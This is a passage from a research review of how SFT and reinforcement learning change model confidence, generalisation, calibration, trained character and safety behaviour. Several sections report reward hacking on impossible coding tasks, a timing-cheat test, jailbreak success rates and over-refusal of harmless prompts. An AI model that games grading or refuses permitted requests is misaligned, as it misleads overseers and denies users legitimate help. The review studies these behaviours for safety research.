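where $\bar r$ is now the model's expected reward. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong answer has 0.6, so the expected reward is 0.4. The logits change by 0.18, 0.06 and −0.24. Both right answers gain, but the more common one gains three times as much, although they earn the same reward. Entropy rises at first because the wrong answer loses its lead. It falls later, as the more common right answer pulls further ahead of the other.

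*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop that strengthens this effect. A model with lower entropy samples fewer kinds of answer, so training has fewer new successes to reinforce, and the model's entropy falls further. A peaked distribution after reinforcement learning is therefore partly a by-product of the method.

### Where the more peaked model does better

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023), an early study of models trained on human feedback, found the pattern that the model-level claim predicts. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned OPT and LLaMA models to summarise text and follow instructions, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with reference answers on test sets that differed from the training data to varying degrees. The SFT models lost more quality on unfamiliar inputs than models that had also learned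 from human feedback, but the SFT models' outputs were more varied in wording, content and logic.

These models are now old, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of confidence. Training on human feedback gives a model new information about which answers people prefer, and it trains the model on text it wrote itself. Either could improve its answers to unfamiliar prompts while making them less varied.

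*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* found a much larger difference. The study gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with equal computation for each. It tested the model on a card game and a navigation task, changing the rules and also the images. In the card game, the model trained on black cards and was tested on red ones. In the navigation task, it trained on routes in New York and was tested in other cities.

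| Change at test time | Initial model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values for face cards, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New values for face cards, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Relative directions, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| New card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

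More SFT made the model worse in every row of the table, which is evidence against the idea that further training makes it robust. The study doesn't report entropy, so we can't tell whether confidence helped the models trained with reinforcement learning. Those models also learned from a checker that flagged wrong answers and let them try again. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule by about 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one round.

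SFT was still needed, because without it the base model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker couldn't score, and every reinforcement learning run failed. But reinforcement learning also failed to restore performance under the new rule when it started from a model with too much SFT. That model kept applying the rule from training.

### Explanations other than confidence

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* tested whether SFT models fail under a new rule because they ignore it. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the model had learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". The test prompt asked for numbers instead, and accuracy on this version rose briefly during SFT, then fell to near zero. The researchers then kept the new prompt but changed the scorer to accept only the old words. The model did nearly as well under this scoring as on the original task.

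So the model could still solve the puzzle, but it had stopped using the part of the prompt that never changed in training. More training on the same prompts made this worse. When the researchers replaced the four direction words with random words in each training example and defined them in the prompt, the model did much better on new instructions, and its success on the fake test fell sharply.

The study also used worked reasoning to help SFT models with harder puzzles, but that reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The finding that SFT can match reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on having examples from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

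The comparison also depends on when SFT stops. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card-game experiment with Llama and Qwen models and tested them throughout training. Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the new card values peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its loss on familiar test problems kept falling and its accuracy on them kept rising.

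Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy but never exceeded the SFT peak. It worked only when it started from a checkpoint between about 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the familiar problems. Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to the rewards. When nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right, the rewards differ little and so provide little training signal. They also suggest that very long SFT leaves too little entropy for exploration, but they measured the entropy of the advantages, not of the model's outputs.

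As the loss fell, the model gave higher probability to reference answers on familiar problems but became less accurate under the new rule. This conflicts with the causal claim, at least when "more robust" means able to follow a changed rule. The result doesn't provide a practical way to decide when to stop SFT, though, because the loss on familiar problems didn't indicate the SFT peak, and finding it required testing on the new rule.

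*RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation based on how far training moves a model from its base model. According to the summary in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning and shifts the output distribution further when the model learns a new task. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the model closer to the base model because it trains on answers the model already gives. This would explain how a model's output distribution can become more peaked while the model keeps its old skills, since sharpening existing preferences may require less change than learning to imitate someone else's text.

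The explanation fits the results for altered training losses that worked mainly by limiting how much the model changed. It doesn't imply that reinforcement learning always does better than SFT, and in the matched comparison by Ren and colleagues, SFT on long worked solutions outperformed GRPO on all five reasoning tests.

### Starting reinforcement learning from a peaked model

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) found that the most confident SFT checkpoint was a poor starting point for reinforcement learning in one of two models, which suggests that peaked outputs are not a reliable sign of successful SFT. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 programming problems with worked reasoning, saved checkpoints after different numbers of epochs, and trained each checkpoint for 400 steps with GRPO. They ran the whole experiment with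 three random seeds and tested on 40 problems from HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks.

| Model and SFT epochs | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | pass@10 after GRPO, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
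| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% | 84.1% |
| 1.9 | 0.274 | 38.3% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.285 | 41.3% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% | 87.5% |

Across the 15 Qwen runs, the best pass@10 during GRPO had a rank correlation of +0.69 with entropy before GRPO and −0.75 with single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) before GRPO. A developer who chose the Qwen checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have picked the worst starting point for GRPO. The DeepSeek runs did not show this reversal.

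Aphale and Liu explain the difference by how often a group provides anything to learn from. If each answer is right with probability $p$, all $g$ answers get the same reward with probability

$$(1-p)^g + p^g$$

The chance that all eight answers in a group are wrong is 19% when $p$ is 0.187, 50% when $p$ is 0.083, and 85% when $p$ is 0.02. In one run, the pass@1 of the Qwen model with 5.8 epochs of SFT fell to 8.5% by step 50 of GRPO and to 2.0% by step 200, when GRPO had little to learn from. DeepSeek's pass@1 started well above 8.3%, the level at which half of the groups would have no correct answer.

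The formula treats all problems as equally hard. If a model never solves half its problems and solves the rest 40% of the time, its average is 20%, and the formula predicts that 17% of groups will be useless, when the actual share is 51%. The explanation also doesn't show why low entropy would make accuracy fall, since eight similar answers can all be right.

Three details weaken the case for a link to entropy, despite the correlation. The Qwen checkpoint at 3.8 epochs had higher entropy than the one at 1.9 but did worse, so the amount of SFT predicts the order of average results better than entropy does. DeepSeek's last checkpoint had about the same entropy as Qwen's at 3.8 epochs, yet it improved under GRPO. The researchers also measured entropy only at the first token of the answer.

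The size of the effect is uncertain too. The best score during training is the highest of several results on only 40 problems, with 20 answers per problem. With 128 answers per problem, the gap between Qwen's first and last checkpoints after GRPO shrank from 32.5 points to 4.4. With the larger sample, GRPO lowered pass@10 for all five Qwen checkpoints, with the largest drop for the one with the longest SFT.

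Making the outputs flatter didn't solve the problem. Aphale and Liu used label smoothing in the 5.8-epoch SFT in a single run. Pass@1 before GRPO rose from 18.7% to 60.0%, but the best pass@10 during GRPO was only 21.4%. They conclude that entropy is necessary but not enough, because label smoothing spreads the extra probability over the whole vocabulary, including useless tokens. The experiment is better evidence that entropy is not enough than that it is necessary.

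### Repairing an overtrained model

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of SFT durations and also tested unfamiliar subjects. They trained EvoLM-4B on mathematics for 2 or 32 epochs, then applied GRPO. The familiar tests were five sets of mathematics problems, and the unfamiliar ones covered science and general knowledge.

| SFT | Entropy (nats) | Familiar tests, before → after GRPO | Unfamiliar tests, before → after GRPO |
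|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 0.184 | 10.8% → 20.0% | 7.4% → 14.1% |
| 32 epochs | 0.024 | 11.8% → 17.5% | 8.3% → 12.2% |
| 32 epochs, then repair | Not given | 8.1% → 19.7% | 2.8% → 15.3% |

The more confident model was slightly better on both kinds of test before GRPO, as the causal claim predicts, but worse on both afterward. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that further training can no longer change the model effectively. During GRPO, the 32-epoch model had larger gradients, but its weights changed less.

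A repair called Rejuvenation averages the overtrained model's weights with those of the base model. It then finds the tokens where SFT changed entropy most, identifies the neurons that contribute most to the model's top prediction there, and resets those neurons to their base values. Averaging alone raised the score on unfamiliar tests after GRPO from 12.2% to 14.8%. Because averaging undoes half of every change SFT made, we can't tell whether the gain came from lower confidence or from moving closer to the base model. The reset targets overconfident tokens more directly, but it added only another 0.5 points.

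The scores on unfamiliar tests are also too low to be a good measure of knowledge. Random guessing would give about 25% on two of the three tests and at least 10% on the third, so even after GRPO the models were probably failing to give a readable answer much of the time. The length of SFT hardly affected the scores of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model trained to handle customer-service tasks. On the same unfamiliar tests, GRPO gave 60.3% after moderate SFT and 59.9% after long SFT, while Rejuvenation gave 60.5%.

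### When a flatter start makes no difference

In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, Shen (2026) compared models that started reinforcement learning with very different entropy and found almost no difference between them by the end of it. Shen trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on geometry problems. One version began with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns to match a larger teacher's token probabilities. Two others began with SFT on the teacher's correct answers. Early in GRPO, the distilled model's entropy was 0.10 to 0.16 nats, compared with 0.015 to 0.04 for the SFT models.

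All three models ended with scores between 53.1% and 53.8% on familiar geometry problems. On MathVista, a broader test of mathematics with images, pass@16 stayed between 88.5% and 89.7% for all three, before and after GRPO. The flatter start neither helped nor hurt, which is evidence against the model-level claim. But Shen ran each version with only one seed, and the distilled model trained on 2,101 problems, while the SFT model trained on only the 807 that the teacher had solved.

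The length of SFT mattered more. After 100 steps of SFT, the model scored 70.7% on MathVista, slightly above the original model's 68.6%. After 200 steps of the same training, it scored 59.1%. The drop occurred before any reinforcement learning, so in this setting more SFT directly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

Other studies changed entropy during reinforcement learning. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared a weak and a strong entropy bonus and found that the strong one better prevented early entropy collapse and gave better test results. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen-3-8B on competition mathematics or on agent tasks that involve using apps, then on the other. Models trained with ordinary GRPO did poorly in the second stage because they had too little entropy left to explore, while models trained with methods that preserve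 entropy kept learning.

However, lower entropy can also accompany improvement. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) reports that early gains in reinforcement learning come from lower entropy in wrong answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) trained models to lower their own entropy. This training steadily reduced average accuracy on four mathematics tests when it came after reinforcement learning, but models that received it first went on to improve during reinforcement learning. This is unusually direct evidence on the causal claim, and it suggests that the effect of added confidence depends on how confident the model already is. It doesn't settle whether the entropy training helped the models that received it first, since they might have improved as much with reinforcement learning alone. The evidence is also limited to mathematics.

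In the biology study by Fesser and colleagues, one to three epochs of SFT followed by reinforcement learning worked best. Together, that study and these results favour a short period of SFT that teaches the format and leaves some variety. They give much less support to using entropy alone to decide when to stop SFT.

### Calibration after each kind of training

A confident model can still be useful on unfamiliar inputs if its confidence drops where it is likely to fail. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared how SFT, GRPO and DPO affect this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on the same data with each method. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities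 of "Yes" and "No".

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT gave much better confidence estimates than GRPO or DPO. According to Xie and colleagues, this is because the SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, whereas reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of an answer with even a slight advantage. Neither GRPO nor DPO raised the calibration error above the starting model's, and only DPO lowered the AUROC, although Xie and colleagues describe both methods as making confidence less reliable.

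They also showed a practical drawback of peaked confidence, using a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's searches only from 25% to 31% of questions, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1. For the SFT version, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so the user could choose how cautious the system should be.

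The training data covered all seven test tasks, including the questions about whether an answer was correct. The good calibration after SFT was therefore measured on familiar inputs. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data can still be badly calibrated when those frequencies change.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that the best training method depends on where in an answer one measures confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of mathematics problems with SFT, GRPO or on-policy distillation and tested it on four sets of competition-style problems. Before the model began reasoning, they measured how peaked its first-token distribution was and used this to predict whether its most common sampled answer would be right. After it finished, they compared a vote among all its answers with a vote among the 10% it was most confident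 in.

| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all answers | Vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

At the first token, the GRPO model showed the reverse of the input-level claim, with a more peaked distribution associated with failure. Once the model had settled on an approach, it became more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and confidence over the whole answer was useful for choosing between them. The distilled model changed in the opposite direction, and late in its answers it was more confident when it was wrong.

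The SFT model's confidence was most useful during reasoning. Li and colleagues abandoned answers when confidence over a stretch of tokens fell too low. At 30% of the usual token budget, the SFT model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9%, because the abandoned answers were more often wrong. Measuring only first-token entropy would not reveal this. For a model trained with GRPO, it could also lead to the opposite conclusion from averaging entropy over the whole answer.

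Li and colleagues then used confidence only from the part of the answer where it had been informative. For GRPO, a vote based on confidence in the last 40% of each answer raised average accuracy to 63.5%, about 6 points above a vote among all answers. They chose these ranges from results on AIME 2024, but the gain was largest on AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to as much as 46.0%. All four tests were in mathematics, like the training data, so a developer would have to check the ranges before using them in another subject.

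## Trained character and safety behaviour in unfamiliar settings

Developers also fine-tune models to have a certain personality and to refuse harmful requests. These cases often have no single right answer, so robustness here means that the trained behaviour still appears when the setting changes. Few of the studies that test this recorded token probabilities. Without them, a study can show that a behaviour is brittle, but not whether a flat output distribution would have predicted it.

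### From chat to an agent's emails

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a method for giving a model a character, along with the models they trained. For each of 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving, they wrote about ten first-person statements. In the first training stage, called distillation, a larger model answered prompts in character, and DPO trained the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own ordinary ones. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the second stage was one epoch of SFT on this text. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

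A small classifier, trained to predict which of the 11 personas had written a reply, was used to check whether a persona showed. Its F1 score combines precision (how often a prediction of "poetic" is right) with recall (what share of the poetic replies it finds), averaged over the personas. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.09. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a chat, and the trained model wrote the next one when the user asked for more. The classifier scored 0.66 to 0.84 after distillation and 0.86 to 0.95 after both stages, so the character usually showed even when the conversation had begun without it.

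In May 2026, a follow-up test evaluated ten of these personas outside chat. Each model received a long system prompt with a list of tools, then a task, and made simulated tool calls until it sent an email. The classifier's input was only the body of the email. The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.94 on ordinary chat replies, depending on the base model, and 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails.

The classifier was trained on chat replies, so the emails were unfamiliar to it as well. A low score could mean that the persona had faded or that the classifier couldn't detect it in an email. Dropping the sarcasm might also have been appropriate when the model was writing on someone else's behalf. In a further experiment, the tester removed the agent material from the system prompt and asked the models to draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the gap came from the agent setting and a smaller part from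 the email format, so the classifier can detect personas in emails reasonably well. The experiment doesn't show which part of the agent setting matters, such as the long prompt, the tool calls or the number of steps.

A change of topic seems to disrupt trained character less. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on in-character answers from one domain and found the same traits in their answers about health, careers and car maintenance, although malice carried over less strongly than sycophancy or fabrication. But a change of format can matter even when the model is not acting as an agent. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found only a weak correlation between the values a model favoured in short answers and those it favoured in long ones.

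The email test offers some support for the idea that more training helps. Scores were near chance before character training, 0.18 to 0.26 after distillation, and 0.29 to 0.55 after the second stage. However, the second stage used a new kind of data, which the model had written about itself, so the result doesn't show that more passes over the first dataset would have worked.

Neither study measured token-level confidence. The models may well have had peaked outputs already, since DPO tends to move probability toward a model's top choices. The models are public and the scores varied widely between personas, so it would be fairly easy to check whether the personas that faded most also had the flattest outputs.

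### Preferences that become less decisive

Arcadia Alignment's 2026 research note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports wider damage in the same character-trained models. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw or unusual trait so they can study it. The note also covers AuditBench, a set of models with hidden flaws such as secret loyalties, and another set of models that behave badly in general after training on narrowly harmful data.

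Its most unusual measure is a decisiveness score, based on the method in *Utility Engineering* (2025). A researcher shows the model two possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asks it to answer only "A" or "B". The researcher repeats the question with the options swapped and records how often each outcome wins. The method then gives every outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, choosing the values that best reproduce the model's answers. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$, it divides the gap between the averages by their combined spread:

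$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The predicted chance that the model picks $x$ is $\Phi(d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1, the model picks the better outcome 92% of the time when the averages differ by 2, and 56% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Arcadia Alignment turns the fitted preferences into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for firmer and more consistent preferences.

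More capable models within a family tend to score higher. Almost every model organism scored well below the model it came from, and the narrowly harmful ones did so across a range of sizes. Many of the model organisms kept their MMLU scores but followed instructions less well and assigned lower probability to ordinary web text.

If fine-tuning flattens a model's output distribution, moving its probabilities for "A" and "B" toward 50% each, its preferences become weaker and its decisiveness score falls. The score can also fall while every output stays peaked. A model that always answers "A" with certainty has zero entropy on each prompt, but when the researcher presents each pair of options in both orders, each outcome wins half the time and the model appears indifferent. Circular preferences have a similar effect. If a model is certain that it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of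 utilities can reproduce its choices, and the best fit treats the three as equal.

A fall in decisiveness is therefore not direct evidence that a model's outputs have become flatter. The web-text measure does use token probabilities, but like any loss on reference text, it can get worse without the outputs becoming flatter. A high decisiveness score also does not prove that a model's values are coherent. *Incoherent Values?*, a preprint that tests preferences by systematically varying the options, concludes that models' values are not yet fully coherent.

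Character training can also make a model more decisive about which traits to adopt, even while weakening its other preferences. Maiya and colleagues let models choose between two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and rated about 150 traits by how often the models chose them. After training, the ratings were much more spread out, so the models had stronger preferences between traits. The rankings of the three base models also became more alike, with their average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

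Commenters on the Arcadia Alignment note accepted that the decisiveness score might point to something real, but one found the other evidence of damage weak. This commenter considered probability on web text a poor measure for instruction-tuned models. The commenter also considered the losses on MMLU small except in models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny, which were unlikely to answer such questions well or follow precise instructions as closely. On this reading, the organisms are worse assistants because their developers trained them to be something else, though the commenter was surprised that instruction following dropped in a Llama model trained for goodness.

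Another dispute is about broken reasoning. After training, one AuditBench model based on Qwen3-14B used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%, and sometimes filled the reasoning space with junk tokens. An AuditBench developer replied that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, using a new prompt format, which probably explains the failure. If so, the failure would come from leaving a skill out of the training data, which is still a kind of brittleness but needn't involve flat outputs.

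The objections are weaker against the note's finding on leaked training text. AuditBench's training documents describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. In 18,584 answers from the Qwen models, 15.2% mentioned that system or its fictional developer. Of 300 such answers the researchers checked, 41% responded to prompts that had nothing to do with AI, which suggests that about 6% of all answers contained a non sequitur. Ren and Sutherland had found that long SFT raises the probability a model assigns to a training answer, even when it follows a different question. If the same process causes these irrelevant mentions, they occur because the model has become too confident in what it learned.

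### Another model's way of reasoning

Training a model on another model's answers can cause a different kind of damage, in which the model gets worse at competition mathematics but mostly keeps its ability to follow instructions and its MMLU scores. The loss is largest on harder problems, which need long chains of reasoning. The researchers who found this tested several explanations, starting with the quality of the teacher, the model that wrote the answers.

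Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also made Qwen models worse at mathematics, so a weak teacher can't be the whole explanation. The decline also didn't depend much on how low a probability the student had assigned to the teacher's text. The student had assigned even lower probability to lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher, but training on them did less harm.

The researchers also ruled out general damage to the weights as the cause of the lost skill. They trained the model on a mix of two kinds of examples, each with its own label in the system prompt. The model lost the skill only under the label used for the teacher's answers, and it still solved the problems under the other label.

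The researchers tentatively conclude that the training pushes a model into a reasoning style it isn't good at using. Qwen models, for example, normally set out their working with mathematical formatting, but stopped after training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The best evidence for this is that a small amount of training on the student's own earlier chat answers, which had nothing to do with the tests, usually restored most of its mathematical ability. Starting the student's solution with a few lines written by its original version also helped. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead of small add-on matrices, the Qwen models still recovered, but Llama 3.3 70B remained somewhat impaired.

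Other remedies were less reliable. Allowing up to 64 attempts narrowed the gap to the original model but did not close it, and reinforcement learning on competition problems helped only in some cases.

Qwen3 models with a reasoning mode lost less when the researchers turned reasoning off during training and back on for the test. But a commenter on the Arcadia Alignment note reported that Qwen3-32B completely lost its ability to reason after full-weight training without reasoning. The difference may come from how much of the model each training method changes, since small add-ons usually did less harm in the commenter's runs too.

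The experiments measured the probability the student assigned to the training text, but not how flat its output distribution was afterward. They still help in judging the proposed remedy. More training fixed the problem when it restored the student's own style, but more training on the teacher's answers would probably have strengthened the style that caused the problem.

### Safety behaviour after SFT alone

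This does not mean that SFT always produces shallow behaviour. The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied the usual Gemini SFT data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining. The team then compared these models with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning and other stages. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. In another test, the model had to speed up a program and could cheat on the timing.

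The SFT-only models scored very close to the released ones throughout. The team concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT together. The team had not expected this and cautions that the result may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

The cheating test puts the model in an agent's coding environment, which may not be unfamiliar to it. Google DeepMind doesn't describe its SFT data, which may cover agent tasks, so the result may not be a fair contrast with the personas that faded in emails. Two models can also behave alike because both fail in the same places. The team didn't report token-level confidence. If reinforcement learning made the released models' outputs more peaked, as it often does, the similar scores would suggest that the extra confidence had little effect on safety, but this would need measuring.

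### Training on beneficial traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) describes OpenAI's 2026 attempt to train good behaviour that carries over to new settings. The researchers wrote conversations around 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, set in 12 domains including medicine, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run. A baseline model had the same amount of training on standard data alone.

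The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests built independently of the training data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined significantly on three. One of the improvements was in deceptive tool use, although the training hadn't rewarded good behaviour with tools.

A stricter experiment limited the special conversations to health. The resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

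The gains depended on what the training rewarded. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead, performance did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they examined. The amount of training can't explain the difference, because the baseline was trained equally.

The trait-trained model was also harder to steer into bad behaviour. When a system prompt instructed the models to give bad medical guidance, the baseline's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful guidance, so the training hadn't simply made the model less responsive to instructions. The trait-trained model also kept more of its good behaviour after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, but it was compared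 with a model from before reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But among prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report token-level confidence, so we can't tell from their study whether the better model had more peaked outputs. In the same study, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.107 across a range of OpenAI models, which is a reason to doubt that any single number could predict safe behaviour in general. A model's average entropy might predict some of those scores, but it couldn't closely track them all.

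### Confident refusals

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave four instruction-tuned models 1,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and averaged token entropy over each response. Across the four models, mean entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 nats for safe responses and from 1.02 to 1.41 for harmful ones. If entropy were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the reported differences would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.66 to 0.76.

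This supports the input-level claim for jailbreaks, but entropy may instead be separating refusals from longer answers, whether or not those answers are harmful. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, while a detailed answer can be worded in many ways. Comparing the entropy of harmful answers with that of helpful answers to harmless questions would test this explanation.

Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to change confidence directly. The reward was the negative of a response's average entropy, and they used no labels for which responses were safe. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that failed, averaged over 20 attack methods.

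| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Low entropy | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Random | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| High entropy | 72.1% | 76.3% |

This is strong evidence for the causal claim in one setting, since the reward measured only confidence, and raising and lowering it had opposite effects. Scores in mathematics and programming didn't fall. But the method worked because a refusal was already these models' most confident response to a harmful request. If a model complied more confidently than it refused, the same reward would presumably make it less safe.

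A jailbreak test counts every refusal as a success. Shen and colleagues found that longer training made the models refuse some harmless questions, and they recommend stopping training before that happens. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, 99.7% of attacks on one model failed, but its score on a general reasoning test fell by 5.6 points.

Unnecessary refusals can also depend on small changes in wording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 harmless prompts grouped by meaning, looking for cases where a model refused one wording but accepted a close paraphrase. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By the study's measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals strongly contradicted its answers to similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The measure includes token probabilities,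 but only to grade contradictions after they occur. The researchers didn't test whether confidence could have predicted them.

### When a decisive model is still easy to lead

*ABHBench* (2026) found that all the models it tested were more consistent in their moral choices than in other choices when the order of the options changed, and most were also more certain about their moral choices. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three leading models departed from their usual choice in fewer than 9% of decisions, on average, when the wording of medical dilemmas changed. The rate rose sharply only when the researchers reversed the ethical content. These results fit *ProSA*'s finding that confidence and consistency go together on factual questions.

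Making a model more decisive doesn't necessarily make its judgement more robust. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model judged its own arguments in pairs, and the winning arguments earned more reward.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
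| Verdict changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice avoids a direct verdict | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model gave firmer verdicts and changed them less often when the options switched places. But it was about as likely as before to side with the person telling the story, more likely to accept a user's framing, and slightly worse at interpreting fables. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, had an even stronger effect, reducing changed verdicts to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

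The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues shows that becoming steadier under one kind of change can leave a model just as easy to sway in other ways. Even the resistance to reordering didn't carry over to a related task. When the same model judged which of two arguments was better, the share of judgements that depended on their order rose from about 30% to 38.5%. The experiment doesn't directly test the claim about flat outputs after SFT, because it used reinforcement learning and didn't measure token-level confidence.
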